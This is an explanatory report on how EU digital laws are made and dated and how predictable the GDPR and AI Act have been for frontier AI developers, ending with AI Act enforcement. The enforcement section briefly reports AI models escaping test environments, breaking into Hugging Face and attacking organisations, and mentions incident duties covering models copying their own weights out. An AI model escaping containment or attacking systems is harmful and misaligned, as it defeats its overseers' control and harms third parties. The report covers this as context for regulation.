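# How long EU digital laws take, how predictable they are, and what that means for frontier AI developers

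## How an EU law is made and which dates matter to a company

The European Union governs digital technology mainly through regulations, which bind directly in all 27 member states. The other main type of law, the directive, binds companies only through the law each state writes to carry it out. Regulations take years to go from proposal to application. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took six, and the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, will not apply in full until 2028. This long process may help a company plan, because the company can see its duties coming, or it may leave the company in doubt for years.

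European officials tend to describe EU technology rules as stable. In an April 2026 interview, Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs, rejected the criticism that these rules stifle innovation. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), which reports the interview, describes Europe's pitch to investors as a stable rulebook, perhaps stricter than others but the same in every member state. Many companies disagree. The open letter *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* complained that regulatory decisions had become "fragmented and unpredictable" just as firms were weighing investments of tens of billions of euros.

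Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. The two EU laws that affect them most are the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model to document the model, summarise its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Stricter duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents, apply to providers of "systemic-risk" models, a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The GDPR applies because training data and user conversations contain personal data, and it may have affected developers more than the AI Act so far. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI traced most regulatory delays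 to model releases in Europe to the GDPR. Developers that also run very large platforms or search engines are also subject to the Digital Services Act and, if the Commission designates them as gatekeepers, the Digital Markets Act.

### From proposal to publication

Most EU laws are made through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) amend and adopt it. The Commission usually consults companies, governments and civil society before making a proposal. It published a white paper on AI fourteen months before it proposed the AI Act, so an attentive company knew the law's subject well before it could read a draft.

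Parliament and the Council then examine the proposal in parallel. In Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its report and speaks for Parliament on the proposal, and the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points and a committee of ambassadors handles the politically sensitive ones, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The Council often publishes a "general approach", a political position that shows Parliament and companies what the governments are likely to support.

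This first reading has no time limit. If it doesn't produce a common text, Parliament and the Council each have three months for a second reading, extendable by one month. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members, 361 of 720, to amend or reject the Council's position at second reading. If the two still disagree, the file goes to a third stage, conciliation, but no file reached it between 2019 and 2024.

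Most of the bargaining takes place in trilogues, closed meetings in which negotiators for Parliament, Council and Commission settle a common text. The EU treaties do not mention them. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 term, roughly three for each file that went through them, and reports that 86% of proposals passed at first reading. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for the provisional compromise, which they revise constantly. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks. This is the hardest stage for a company to follow, because it knows the opening positions but has to guess, clause by clause, which will survive.

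The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) reports that, in the same term, files that ended at first reading took 17 months on average and those that went to a second reading took 39. The 17-month average is a poor guide to how long a large digital law takes, because it includes urgent files and codifications that needed no negotiation. The AI Act took about three years.

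Once the negotiators have a deal, the formal steps go quickly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, is a recent example. This regulation amended the AI Act and postponed some of its duties. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The act is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 24 July.

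### Entry into force and application

A law enters into force, or becomes part of the legal order, on the date its text specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, the drafting manual of the three institutions, allows a shorter gap only on grounds of urgency. The AI Omnibus needed a shorter gap because the default rule would have brought it into force on 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk duties it was meant to postpone had begun to apply. It entered into force three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

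A company must comply with each duty in a law from that duty's application date. Entry into force alone rarely obliges it to do anything. The drafting manual gives several reasons for setting the application date later than entry into force: the people and firms under the duty need time to prepare, new supervisory bodies have to be set up first, and the Commission may have to adopt detailed measures after consulting those bodies. The manual also tells drafters to write dates as day, month and year, and to avoid clauses that tie application to a future event, such as a finding by the Commission, because nobody can tell from such a clause when the duty begins.

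These reasons apply more strongly to some parts of a law than to others, so one law can have many application dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists eight milestones, from entry into force in August 2024 to August 2028. The legislators explained the original staggered dates in the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 179*). Prohibitions came first because the legislators considered the risks unacceptable. The rules on supervisory bodies came before the main duties so that supervisors would be in place when those duties applied. Duties for GPAI models came a year before the general date because the technology was moving fast, so their developers got some of the shortest notice.

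A transitional period adds a further date for products already on sale, so that a company can adapt without pulling them from the market. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave providers of generative AI systems four extra months to start marking AI-made content if the system was on the market before 2 August 2026. The rules are more generous for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit or built into regulated products. A company that has lawfully sold one unit before the application date may go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. This exemption suits a maker of medical scanners better than a company that updates its software every few weeks.

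Enforcement may start on a separate date. GPAI duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and impose fines only from August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A developer's legal position in the autumn of 2025 therefore depended on whether it had released a model before or after the duties began that August.

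These dates give two measures, lead time and slippage. Lead time is the interval between the first published text of a duty and the date it applies. It has to be measured separately for each duty, because some duties are added after a law is proposed. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no chapter on GPAI models, so counting from that proposal would overstate how much warning developers had of those duties. Slippage is the difference between the application date legislators first set for a duty and the date it actually applies.

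### The instruments that fill in a law

The text in the Official Journal is seldom the last word on what a company must do. Seven kinds of instrument can add to it or settle its meaning:

- Through delegated acts the Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law, for instance by deciding which of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to limit where other product laws already give equivalent protection.
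- Through implementing acts the Commission sets uniform detail for carrying a law out, such as the procedure by which a company under investigation gets access to its file.
- In guidelines the Commission or a group of regulators explain how they read a law, as when the Commission set 10^23 training operations as a marker of a GPAI model, a figure absent from the AI Act itself, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports.
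- Codes of practice are voluntary commitments on which a developer can rely to show that it complies, although the legislators describe their legal effect as limited.
- Harmonised standards are technical specifications from the European standards bodies and, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, create a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal carries them.
- A regulator's decision applies the law to one company, by an order or a fine, and leaves the others to infer what it means for them.
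- Rulings of the EU's Court of Justice settle what a provision means, normally with effect back to the day the provision began to apply, a point that Maciejewski and Theilen (2017), in *Temporal Aspects of the Interaction between National Law and EU Law*, discuss.

Each instrument has its own timetable, which can fall behind the law's. The AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's notice announcing this, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, still listed the guidelines on those duties as a draft.

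### Three kinds of predictability

Predictability has three parts: how well a company can foresee when a rule will apply (timing predictability), what it will require (content predictability), and how authorities will interpret and enforce it (enforcement predictability).

A hypothetical law requires every chatbot provider, from 1 March 2029, to take "appropriate measures" to protect minors. Timing predictability is high because the date is firm. Content predictability is low because "appropriate measures" could mean a warning label or an identity check on every user, and the Commission has promised guidelines only for late 2028. Enforcement predictability is also low because 27 national authorities will share the work, some of them do not exist yet, and none has said whether it will start with letters or with fines. Years of notice are of little use to a company's engineers if they learn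 what to build only a few months before the deadline.

The real AI Act has shown the same pattern. IAPP's *Developers prepare for uncertainty, look to prior regulations* (2025) reports a talk by Ronan Davy, a lawyer at Anthropic, who expected case law, regulators' tactics and industry standards to take time to develop. He was fairly relaxed about the ambiguity this would leave for developers in the meantime. In July 2026, Data Protection Report found that most member states were not on track to set up their market surveillance authorities by the August deadline.

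Predictability is different from leniency. A law can be strict but highly predictable, like a ban with a sharp definition and a fixed date, or mild but unpredictable, like a light reporting duty whose scope the regulator revises every year. Postponing a duty makes the law more lenient but also gives companies a reason to doubt the next date. Public debate often confuses the two. *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* called for clear rules, consistent application and permission to use European data. The first two would make the law more predictable, while the third would make it more lenient. The signatories would have strongly opposed a ban on training with Europeans' data, even if it were clear and uniform.

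### What EU law promises

Two principles of EU law appear to guarantee stable rules. Legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise, and their application to be foreseeable. The protection of legitimate expectations lets a company hold an authority to expectations that the authority itself created. Both principles bind the EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law.

A legislator can still change its mind about a date set in law. In *Plantanol GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Darmstadt* (2009), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a German tax exemption for biofuels that was due to last until the end of 2009. Plantanol, a small firm, had sold a blend of rapeseed oil and diesel since 2005. In December 2006 the German legislature withdrew the exemption for such blends from 1 January 2007. The Court held that legal certainty does not require laws to stay unchanged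 and that a state may end such a scheme early, even without exceptional circumstances. It also held that a company cannot plead legitimate expectations if a "prudent and circumspect" operator could have foreseen the change. The governing coalition had announced the withdrawal in November 2005, but the legislature had confirmed the 2009 date only five months before the exemption ended. The Court left the German judges to decide whether such an operator could have foreseen the withdrawal.

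The principles of legal certainty and legitimate expectations give companies some protection. In *Case C-315/96*, on customs tariffs, the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that the EU legislature may have to protect traders who would otherwise suffer unforeseeable and irreparable damage. The principles also apply when officials go back on a settled individual case. Lexxion's *The Principles of Legal Certainty and Protection of Legitimate Expectations* describes a June 2025 ruling that the Commission had breached both by reopening a state aid case. They offer a frontier developer much less protection against a new or amended law, and the slow procedure weakens its case further, because a company that could read the proposal years before the vote will struggle to persuade a court that the law took it by surprise.

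## The GDPR: six years to apply, and longer to settle what it means for AI

The GDPR replaced a 1995 privacy directive. It took 76 months to go from proposal to application. Lawmakers spent the first 51 months negotiating the text. For about two years after that, companies had the final text and knew when it would apply to them. Most of the dates below come from EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2012/0011/COD*, the official record of the legislative process.

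| Step | Date | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts the proposal | 25 January 2012 | 0 |
| Parliament adopts its first-reading position | 12 March 2014 | 25 |
| Council agrees its general approach | 15 June 2015 | 40 |
| Negotiators reach a deal in trilogue | 15 December 2015 | 46 |
| Parliament and Council sign the act | 27 April 2016 | 51 |
| Official Journal publishes it | 4 May 2016 | 51 |
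| Entry into force | 24 May 2016 | 51 |
| Application | 25 May 2018 | 76 |

### What took four years

Members of Parliament tabled almost 4,000 amendments. The civil liberties committee, whose rapporteur was the German Green Jan Philipp Albrecht, took until October 2013 to combine them into a single text. Supporters had hoped to finish before the May 2014 European elections but missed that target by almost two years.

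The Council was the main reason the law took so long. EUR-Lex lists eleven dates between December 2012 and June 2015 on which its members or their officials discussed the file before they had a common position. Some governments wanted another directive instead of a regulation. Others wanted more freedom for their public authorities. The hardest dispute was over who should supervise a company active in many countries. The Commission had proposed that only the authority in the country of the company's main base should do so. In December 2013 the Council's lawyers warned that this would make it too hard for people elsewhere to get a remedy. The governments eventually agreed on the law a few chapters at a time. The trilogues, which ISW Legal's *The Process* dates from 24 June 2015, then took less than six months.

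Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance began in June 2013, while the committee was working on the law. They probably affected its content more than its timetable. A draft that leaked in December 2011 had restricted companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign courts and agencies. The draft appears in *General Data Protection Regulation*, an archive kept by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Commission dropped the restriction before its formal proposal, amid lobbying from the United States. Parliament put it back after the disclosures, and a softer version survives as Article 48.

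### What changed on the way

A company that prepared from the 2012 proposal would have got the broad design right but many of the details wrong. The maximum fine started at 2% of worldwide turnover, rose to 5% in Parliament's version and ended at 4%, or €20 million if that is higher. The deadline for reporting a data breach to the authority went from 24 hours to 72. The age below which a child needs a parent's consent to use an online service was 13 in the proposal. It became 16 in the last weeks of the trilogues, but each member state can lower it to 13.

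The GDPR also changed supervision. The authority in a company's home country still leads, but it has to consult the other national authorities. A new body made up of all the national authorities, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), settles their disputes.

The Commission's 2012 proposal would have let it specify, sector by sector, when companies can rely on "legitimate interests" to process personal data. Parliament and the Council removed this power, a deletion that attracted less attention but matters more for AI. The GDPR lets a company process personal data only on one of six legal bases. A developer that trains a model on web pages cannot realistically ask everyone named on them for consent, so it has to rely on legitimate interests. This basis covers processing that is necessary for a legitimate purpose, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it, and reasonable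 people will weigh these differently. Because only two of the proposal's 26 powers to adopt delegated acts survived, and this was not one of them, national authorities, the Board and the courts were left to decide when the basis applies, with no deadline.

### A date that held

The legislators kept the two years of preparation that the Commission had proposed, and nobody postponed the deadline afterwards. Enforcement followed fairly quickly. Campaigners filed complaints against Google and Facebook on the first day, and the French authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019. The EDPS, which supervises the EU institutions' data processing, complained in its annual report for 2018 that companies were treating the law as "a legal puzzle, in order to preserve their own way of doing things".

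OpenAI published the first of its GPT models in June 2018, less than three weeks after the GDPR began to apply. Legislators had written the law with databases, social networks and online advertising in mind, and several of its duties are hard to apply to language models. People have a right to have their data corrected or erased, but a trained model has no separate record of each person that an engineer could edit. Personal data must be accurate, but chatbots invent facts about real people. Information on health, religion or political opinion needs a special justification in addition to the ordinary legal basis, and any large collection of web pages contains a lot of it. For almost five years, no authority made a frontier developer address these problems.

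### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT had been public for four months. Ten days before the order, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no apparent legal basis for gathering it in bulk to train its models, produced false statements about individuals, and did not check that users met its own minimum age of 13. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

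A single national authority made the decision without giving OpenAI any notice. OpenAI did not yet have an establishment in the EU, so the rule that gives one authority the lead did not apply, and every other national authority was also free to act. None of the others shut the service down, and in April they set up a joint task force under the Board.

On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for ChatGPT's return, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a proper privacy notice, give users and non-users a way to object to the use of their data, and ask for users' ages. It also had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and choose either consent or legitimate interests instead. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, but the case continued. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained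 on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court.

OpenAI could have foreseen the objections about notice and age checks. Telling people what happens to their data is one of the clearest duties in the GDPR, and eight weeks earlier the Garante had blocked another American chatbot, Replika, largely over the risks to children. The legal basis for training was much harder to predict. No authority had ruled on it for a model of this kind, and the Garante itself first found no apparent basis, then named two possible ones twelve days later.

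### Meta's pause and the Board's opinion

Meta's case is a better test, because Meta had a European headquarters, a lead authority in Ireland and a large legal department, and it consulted regulators first. In May 2024 it began telling European users that from 26 June it would train its AI models on their public posts and comments. It cited legitimate interests as its legal basis and let users object through a form. The Vienna privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries in early June. On 14 June, twelve days before the start date, Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which was acting with its counterparts in other countries. Meta said it was disappointed and that the authorities had known about the plan since March.

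The authorities had not agreed on whether legitimate interests could cover this kind of training, or on what safeguards it would need, but nobody had found that Meta was breaking the law. Even the meaning of "legitimate interest" was in dispute. The Dutch authority had long held that a purely commercial interest could not count as legitimate. The Court of Justice rejected that view in October 2024, in a case about a tennis association that had passed its members' details to sponsors.

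In September 2024 the Irish authority, which had just been in court with X over the training of its chatbot Grok, asked the Board for an opinion that would bring all the national authorities into line. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. It dealt with three questions:

- *Does a trained model itself contain personal data?* It may. A developer can call a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about a person from it, or of getting such data out through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge this model by model.
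- *Can legitimate interests justify training and use?* Yes, if the developer passes the usual test: the interest is lawful and real, the processing is necessary for it, and people's rights do not outweigh it. What people could reasonably expect matters, and so do safeguards such as an easy way to object.
- *What if a developer trained a model unlawfully?* This may make later use of the model unlawful too, including use by another company that failed to check. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation.

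The Board thus ruled out the worst outcome for developers, a finding that training without consent is always illegal. But it gave them little they could turn into an engineering specification. In much of the opinion, the Board said the answer depends on the case, and it did not address several hard subjects, including sensitive categories of data.

It was enough for Meta, which announced in April 2025 that it would start training on 27 May, with clearer notices and a simpler objection form. The Irish authority reviewed the plan, asked for changes and let it go ahead, on condition that Meta report back in the autumn. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. The Hamburg authority had opened its own urgent procedure but dropped it. The question had delayed Meta by eleven months, and the final plan was roughly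 the original one with better safeguards.

### The pending amendment

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to clarify how it applies to AI, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The postponement of the AI Act's duties was in the same package but was adopted separately and much faster.

A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the people concerned would have an unconditional right to opt out. The law firm criticised a clause that would let member states require consent instead, saying this would undermine uniform rules across the EU. A second provision would cover sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to remove it, if removal would take disproportionate effort.

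Specialists disagree about whether Article 88c would change anything. The data protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, thought it unnecessary. Their joint opinion of February 2026, summarised in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, pointed out that Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interests in some cases. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* similarly says that the article "clarifies, but it does not transform", and notes that a right to object is worth little once a model has learned from the data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes it as writing into law a practice that many providers already follow but whose legality was disputed. By contrast, noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's version a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any processing in the context of AI lawful. Such wide disagreement among specialists suggests that the existing law is unclear.

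The article's progress through the Council has also been hard to predict. In March 2026, Latvia objected that rules for a single technology would break with the GDPR's principle of technological neutrality (Council of the EU, 2026). A compromise text of 15 April explicitly opposed the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 8 June the member states' ambassadors failed to agree on the wider package, and two days later a new draft deleted the article, as iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reports.

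The new Irish presidency's draft of 2 October again let companies rely on legitimate interests to train AI, and added an explicit right to object (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify any use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia repeated the point about neutrality, while Germany pressed for far larger changes and had held up a vote. The Council adopted its position on 21 October, with the article renumbered as 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

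The Council rejected other parts of the proposal, including a narrower definition of personal data, which governments had opposed since February, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council also dropped Article 41a, which would have given a body other than the Board authority to interpret what counts as personal data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the deletion, arguing that the Board's culture is the source of the problem. This is the second time member states have preferred to leave interpretation with the regulators, after the Commission's powers were deleted from the 2012 proposal.

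Parliament has yet to take a position, and trilogues cannot begin until it does. Its two lead negotiators, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand and the conservative Aura Salla, have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Ströbele Romero quotes Kaljurand as refusing any compromise on data protection and Salla as calling for real deregulation. They were aiming for February 2027, but in early December 2026 Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, reported on its *Digital Omnibus* page that Parliament's talks had paused over a split inside Salla's group, the European People's Party. Developers therefore have to plan their 2027 training runs under the existing text.

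### A stable text or an unknown one

On one reading, the GDPR has been predictable. The provisions that govern training have not changed since 2016, and the legitimate-interests test was already in the 1995 directive. The authorities' answers were also broadly consistent. The Garante allowed legitimate interests as an option in April 2023, the Board accepted the basis in principle in December 2024, and the Irish authority let Meta use it in May 2025. A careful lawyer could have guessed in 2022 that training would be lawful with good notice, a working way to object and some effort to filter out sensitive data, and would have been more or less right.

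The case against is that the lawyer could only guess. The first EU-wide answer came six and a half years after the law began to apply and two years after ChatGPT's release. Developers got it through regulatory interventions that gave OpenAI no warning and Meta twelve days' notice, even though Meta had approached the regulators months earlier. There is still no general rule for when a model counts as anonymous, how far the right to erasure applies to a trained model, or how much sensitive data is too much.

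The second reading fits frontier developers better, at least up to 2025. Since then they have had a usable answer on the legal basis, though it was expensive to obtain. OpenAI caused some of the trouble itself, and some would have arisen under any general privacy law applied to a technology its drafters had not imagined. That also limits how much the long procedure can help a company. Six years of notice helped firms prepare for duties their lawyers could foresee, such as breach reports and consent forms. It gave developers effectively no lead time on whether they may train a language model on the public web, because nobody had asked that question while legislators were writing the text.

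## The AI Act: from the 2021 proposal to enforcement against frontier models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not cover frontier developers' models, so even a law written for AI left them guessing, as the GDPR had. The proposal regulated AI according to its use. It would have banned a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk systems, made chatbots disclose that they are machines, and imposed no new duties on most other software. A company selling a tool that ranks job applicants would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, but the company that trained the language model inside it would not. OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier, but the drafters were thinking of systems built for one purpose.

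| Step | Date | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes its white paper | 19 February 2020 | 14 months before |
| Commission adopts the proposal | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Council agrees its general approach | 6 December 2022 | 19 |
| Parliament adopts its position | 14 June 2023 | 25 |
| Negotiators reach a political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 31 |
| Official Journal publishes the act | 12 July 2024 | 38 |
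| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| GPAI duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |

The Act's last article set the original timetable. Most of the law was to apply from 2 August 2026, two years after entry into force. The Commission had proposed the same interval in 2021, but the Council had asked for three years. The bans applied after six months and the GPAI duties after twelve, while high-risk AI built into regulated products had until August 2027. Legislators have since postponed the high-risk duties, but the GPAI duties and the Commission's power to enforce them began on their original dates.

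The bans affect frontier developers less, because they target uses such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight bans that took effect in February 2025 and a ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, that takes effect in December 2026. The AI Omnibus added the ninth in July 2026, so makers of image generators had less than five months between publication and application.

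### How general-purpose models entered the text

In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council circulated a draft under which placing a general-purpose system on the market would not, by itself, bring it under the AI Act. Six months later the French presidency reversed this and drafted a new title of the Act to regulate such systems.

The Council's general approach of December 2022 kept the French idea. A general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements. These would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, due within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. A provider would be exempt if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. Developers could see that regulation was likely, but not what they would have to do.

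At least one developer was following the proposal closely. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, as TIME reported the following June. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, six days before the Council settled its position.

Parliament was still working on its own text and had time to react. In June 2023 it adopted an article on "foundation models", large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Every provider of one, whatever its size, would have had to:

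- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy
- check its training data for bias and suitability
- reach appropriate levels of performance and cybersecurity
- document the model and register it in an EU database
- publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, if the model generated content.

The final Act kept the last item in a broader form, as a duty to summarise all training data. It dropped registration and the idea of treating all models alike. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency, which was negotiating for the Council, suggested lighter duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable. Companies could follow these talks only through leaks and contacts.

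The talks then nearly broke down. On 10 November, at a technical meeting, France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper about a week later, the three governments proposed that the law regulate applications and leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish model cards describing what a model can do and where it fails. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied against the rules. Parliament's negotiators would not accept a law that left out the models behind ChatGPT.

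For about four weeks, a developer could reasonably have expected a strict regime, a voluntary one or the collapse of the whole law. The deal reached on 8 December, after three days of talks, kept binding duties for every GPAI model but applied the heavy ones only to models with systemic risk. It also exempted most open-source models from the documentation duties and allowed developers to show compliance through a code of practice.

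A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act and can designate models below it. When the negotiators agreed on the threshold, the Commission thought it would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models that large by mid-2025. The threshold is at least easy to plan around, because a developer knows its computing budget before a training run starts.

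Even after the December deal, the Act was not quite certain to become law. Negotiators had agreed on principles, and officials then spent weeks writing the articles. A journalist published the leaked text on 22 January 2024. France held out for changes until the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 2 February.

The lead time for the GPAI duties depends on which of these texts one counts from:

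| Text | What it told a frontier developer | Full months to 2 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nothing about GPAI models | 51 |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Regulation is likely, in a form that legislators later dropped | 31 |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Documentation, risk reduction and a copyright summary, for all models | 25 |
| Political agreement, December 2023 | Two tiers, divided at 10^25 operations | 19 |
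| Official Journal, July 2024 | Final wording and firm dates | 12 |

The fair starting point for measuring notice depends on the duty. For a maker of hiring software, it is the original proposal, which came 63 months before the date legislators first set for the high-risk duties. For the duty to summarise training data, it is Parliament's text, which gives 25 months. The systemic-risk duties in their present form date from the political agreement, so developers had 19 months' notice, or 37% of the 51 months counted from the proposal. That is still decent notice by the standards of most business regulation. But it is also about the time between the releases of GPT-4 and the first version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, so a developer could expect to be training a different kind of model by the time the duties applied.

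### The Code of Practice

The wording developers received in July 2024 was general. A provider of a systemic-risk model has to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. Legislators left the detail to a Code of Practice. They told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, to have it ready by 2 May 2025, which would have given developers three months to read it before their obligations began.

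The Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with almost a thousand participants, among them developers, academics, rights holders and campaign groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text in four working groups. They published drafts in November, December and March and collected comments on each. The chairs also held separate workshops with model providers, which campaign groups resented.

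The drafts changed in substance. The first draft listed six types of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final version requires developers to always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, for which there is no fixed list.

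The AI Office missed the May deadline, saying that participants had asked for more time. Political pressure was also growing, and in April the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code. The final text appeared on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties applied. The Commission published its guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover on 18 July, and the template for the training-data summary on 24 July. On Friday 1 August, the day before the duties began, it confirmed that the Code was adequate.

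The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety and security. The first two apply to all GPAI models and the third only to those with systemic risk. Much of its value to a developer lies in turning adjectives into numbers and documents. "Without undue delay", for instance, became a set of deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement:

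- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The documentation duty now means filling in a form. The duty to assess risks means writing a framework, sending the AI Office a report on each model before its release and, in most cases, having independent outsiders test the model. The copyright policy must now include obeying the machine-readable instructions that websites use to exclude crawlers. The guidelines also settled a question that had worried companies building on other people's models. A company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

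The Code left some of the hardest questions open. It requires each developer to define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, so it sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be before its developer must hold it back. It also binds only the companies that sign it. Most frontier developers signed, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the AI Office by other means that it complies with the Act.

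To soften the effect of the Code's late publication, the Commission promised that for a year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them catch up. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026 anyway, so signatories effectively had almost thirteen months after the final Code before they could be fined for a mistake. They were still under a legal duty from the start, and a customer's lawyer or an investor would have expected them to meet it.

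### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers during a crisis. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Its scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the Office to systemic risks, had existed since June.

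*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Commission's powers article by article, and they run roughly from mild to severe. The Commission can demand documents and information, then evaluate a model itself or have experts do so. It can order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Before issuing an order, it usually holds a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It can also fine providers for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

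The AI Office began with its mildest enforcement step, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that developers of the most advanced models were asked how they protect models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries received questions about copyright.

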